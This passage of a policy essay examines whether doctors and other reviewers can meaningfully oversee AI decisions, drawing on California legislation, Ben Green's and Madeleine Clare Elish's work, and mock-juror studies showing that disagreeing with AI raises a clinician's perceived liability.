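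The law's main weakness is what it counts as corroboration. The June version required the reviewer to conduct an "independent investigation", according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). The final text lets the reviewer use the same data that produced the output. The law firm CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) advises employers that the reviewer will need to consult evaluations, personnel files and interviews, but the law allows these as alternatives and does not require them.

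The committee's analysis describes a company that installed AI cameras in its delivery vans. The system penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video could see the other car, but one who had only the system's log of safety violations would find the same violations and confirm them, much as a reader may mistake a second paper from the same trial for independent support.

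California also has a new law for medicine, AB 1979, which the governor signed on 30 September. According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker* (2026), it requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to ensure that professionals keep the ability to exercise independent judgement when a program informs their care. The version that the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026) described in May would have prohibited clinical decisions based solely on a program's output. The signed version gives patients less protection, because a doctor can keep the ability to disagree with a program but never have time to use it.

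### Oversight that people cannot carry out

All these laws assume that a person who reviews a machine's output can tell when it is wrong. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, challenged that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies from around the world. Some banned fully automated decisions, some required that officials be free to override the machine, and others required meaningful human involvement. He found little evidence that people could provide the oversight that any of these policies relied on.

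Green also objects that such policies can make things worse. A public body can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who checks it, even if the official catches few of its mistakes. The policy then gives the public false reassurance and makes it easier to adopt a system that should have been rejected. The system's developers and the managers who bought it can also shift the blame to the official.

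The experiments on overrides support much of this, since most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. But a few did better, and the endoscopists in the colorectal study improved on their tool. Some people can oversee some machines, so a law is mistaken if it assumes that everyone can or that nobody can.

Green's alternative allows for this. He proposes replacing reliance on individual overseers with "institutional oversight", in which a public body must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all. If it plans to have people check the output, it must produce evidence that they can do so effectively. The public then reviews the justification and any such evidence, and the body may adopt the algorithm only after democratic approval.

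For a hospital, this would mean testing its doctors with the program before relying on them to correct it. The hospital would have to repeat the test when the supplier updates the program. A private hospital also has no obvious equivalent of a democratic vote. Approval in advance doesn't help a patient whom the program harms a year later, so somebody would still have to hear that patient's complaint.

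In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on a nearby operator who had little control over what went wrong. She compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the driver, but a "moral crumple zone" protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear power station. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent a signal to close the valve, but the operators thought it meant the valve had closed. They then made the problem worse by reducing the flow of emergency water. Early accounts emphasised their errors, although the design of the panel had misled them. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after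 its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misjudged the situation. Automation had left them with less practice at flying by hand, and they had to take over at the most difficult moment.

A doctor with one minute to veto a prescription is in a similar position, as is one whose skills have declined through years of relying on the program, if that decline proves real. Elish's cases show how blame can be misplaced, but they don't show that operators are usually blameless. A doctor who had an hour, saw the two falls in the notes and still let the prescription through would deserve some of the blame.

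### What a named decision-maker can provide

Involving a person in the decision may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy. The family can question a doctor, who can admit that nobody told the program about the patient's falls. A patient who objects to a decision can talk to someone with a duty to listen. A person can also stop the program from repeating a harmful error. If a laboratory changes its units and the program misreads them, the program will give every patient the wrong dose until somebody notices. A doctor who sees three strange doses in one morning can call the pharmacy.

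These benefits are separate from accuracy, the JAMA essay's reason for removing doctors, but keeping doctors to provide them may make decisions less accurate. Suppose a program gets 880 of 1,000 decisions right, and having a doctor review every decision lowers the total to 870. Ten more patients then get the wrong decision so that all 1,000 can have a person who answers for theirs. Some patients might accept that trade-off, but a hospital should tell them about it.

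The hospital could also let the program decide and have a doctor review only the decisions that patients contest. Suppose patients contest 50 decisions, of which 30 were wrong. If the doctor corrects 20 of those but wrongly overturns five of the 20 that were right, the number of correct decisions rises by 15, to 895. Appeals would miss some errors, because a patient who was relieved to get an unnecessary treatment has no reason to complain, and a very ill patient may not be able to.

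The case for having a named person answer for a decision is strongest when that person can explain and reverse it. The case is weaker when the person approves each decision in advance, because a hurried approval gives no considered reason for the decision and is unlikely to prevent harm.

### What mock jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

Liability could also change how doctors use their authority. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, a November Axios report (Bettelheim, 2026), describes a study of how jurors might treat a radiologist who disagreed with an AI system. Michael Bernstein of Brown University led the study, published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025.

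*Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, from 2 Minute Medicine, describes a study that presented 1,334 American adults with two fictional lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions. In three of them, there was no AI, the AI had also missed the abnormality, or the AI had found it. The other two added the AI's error rate. The table gives results for the brain bleed from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and from Bettelheim.

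| What participants learned | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |

If the five groups were about equal in size, chance probably doesn't explain the gap between 56 and 73 per cent, but it could explain the gap between 56 and 50. Disagreeing with the AI clearly hurt the radiologist, while agreeing with it may not have helped much. In the lung cancer case, 79 per cent sided with the patient when the AI had found the tumour, again more than when the AI had missed it. Participants who knew the AI's error rate were more lenient towards a radiologist who had disagreed with it. Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI is magic and gets everything right.

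The radiologist was wrong in every version, so the AI was right whenever the two disagreed. The study therefore measured the penalty for missing something the AI had found. It could not test whether radiologists are penalized for disagreeing correctly, because a radiologist who rightly dismisses a false alarm leaves no injured patient to sue. Participants also read a written summary and answered individually, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and deliberates.

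In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues studied advice about treatment rather than diagnosis. They repeated an experiment that Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer had run with 2,000 American adults for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021). In the scenario, a doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and an AI system recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or a nonstandard one. The doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms the patient in every version.

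The new study analysed answers from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' answers are relevant because German courts appoint medical experts whose opinions often decide a case, while in the United States a jury of laypeople usually decides. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision.

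| Dose the doctor gave | The AI's advice | American public | German public | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard, so the doctor followed it | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Nonstandard, so the doctor rejected it | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Nonstandard, so the doctor followed it | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | Standard, so the doctor rejected it | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

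(The paper gives one of the German physicians' ratings as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that when the AI recommended standard care, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept the advice than to reject it. When it recommended nonstandard care, the groups rated accepting and rejecting the advice as about equally reasonable. Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI, although some legal scholars had feared it would, and that it leaves doctors free to choose when the AI recommends something unusual.

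When doctors gave the same dose, American participants rated them 0.42 points higher if the AI had recommended it, whether or not the dose was standard. A matching recommendation also raised the rating in all four German comparisons, though chance could explain two of them. A doctor who follows the guidelines and gives the standard dose may therefore look slightly less reasonable because a program recommended something else.

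These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and even the lowest rating was above the midpoint. They come from answers about a single cancer case, collected in 2023 and 2024. But they are consistent with the radiology study on which side is safer for a doctor whose patient comes to harm.

### The incentive to defer

A small change in the risk of losing a lawsuit can alter what a doctor does. Suppose a radiologist fears missing a bleed four times as much as ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan, and only because of a possible lawsuit. The formula for treatment thresholds then implies that the radiologist should order the scan when the chance of a bleed is above 20 per cent. If an AI has flagged the bleed, a radiologist who misses it has a 73 per cent chance of losing in court, up from 56 per cent. Missing it is then 5.2 times as bad for the radiologist as an unnecessary scan, and the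 threshold falls to 16 per cent.

The flag may be good evidence of a bleed, which is a reason to scan more flagged patients. The lower threshold is an additional effect that reduces the radiologist's legal risk and has nothing to do with the patient's interests. Patients bear the extra radiation and worry, and someone else pays for the scans. Bernstein told Bettelheim that he is concerned about this kind of "defensive medicine".

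If most doctors respond this way, the program can in effect make the decisions, even though doctors still sign them and remain liable. The hospital also loses its second opinion. Its records would show doctors and the program agreeing on almost everything, which could look like proof that the program is accurate. The judges who more often followed an algorithm's advice to detain just before an election show that people do respond to the risk of blame, though that risk was political.

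There is less evidence that doctors already respond in this way to the risk of a lawsuit. The mock-juror studies measured how other people judged a doctor, not how doctors behave. In the Danish experiment, physicians underused the AI tool, and none mentioned liability.

However, doctors have reason to worry that they will be blamed. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins researchers who found that people consistently held physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Because the doctor appears to control the technology, they wrote, "responsibility unduly shifts to the human operator", which is close to what Elish described.

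### What a decisive role requires

A person needs time to check a recommendation rather than just sign it. Clinicians spent about ten minutes on each MedEvidence question. At that rate, a doctor checking 30 recommendations a day would need five hours. A hospital that can't provide those hours would do better to send the doctor fewer cases than to record reviews that didn't really happen.

The doctor also needs access to the evidence without going through the program. For the stroke patient, that means the two trial reports, the registry study, the full notes and a conversation with the patient. If the program left the unfavourable trial out of its summary, a doctor who reads only the summary will not notice the omission. California's June draft, with its independent investigation, came closer to this standard than the law that passed.

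A doctor must be able to override the program without a manager's permission and without giving a longer justification than an acceptance requires. If agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes a form and a telephone call, a busy doctor will agree more often than the evidence warrants. Where delay is safe, the hospital can hold a prescription until the doctor acts, so that a lack of time does not count as approval. Someone the doctor can reach must also have the power to suspend the program, since overriding it for one patient leaves the next patient exposed to the same mistake.

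Finally, the doctor needs protection for overrides made for good reasons. If the doctor records the reason, such as "two falls this winter, not in the program's data", a court can judge that reason as well as the fact that the doctor disagreed with a machine. The hospital can help by tracking how often the program is wrong, since mock jurors were more lenient when they knew its error rate. Bettelheim also reports a later finding by Bernstein's group that double-checking AI results could make jurors more likely to think a doctor had met the duty of care, though doctors may not have time to double-check.

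In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for state and federal laws that would shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients, and for rules requiring AI companies to carry insurance and disclose their products' limitations. These rules would move some of the cost to the companies that control the technology. A general shield is harder to defend, because it could protect a doctor who accepted bad advice without reading it as well as one who judged carefully but was wrong.

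California law already prevents a defendant who built or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. In 2026 the legislature passed a more specific bill, AB 2575, which was written to stop a company or hospital from escaping liability by arguing that a clinician should have overridden the program (CalMatters, 2026). That would make it harder to use the clinician as a moral crumple zone, while leaving the patient someone to sue.

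The California Board of Behavioral Sciences described a proposed rule that would stop employers from retaliating against workers solely for overriding a clinical program or relying on it. Workers would still have to meet the usual standard of care, so a careless override could count against them.
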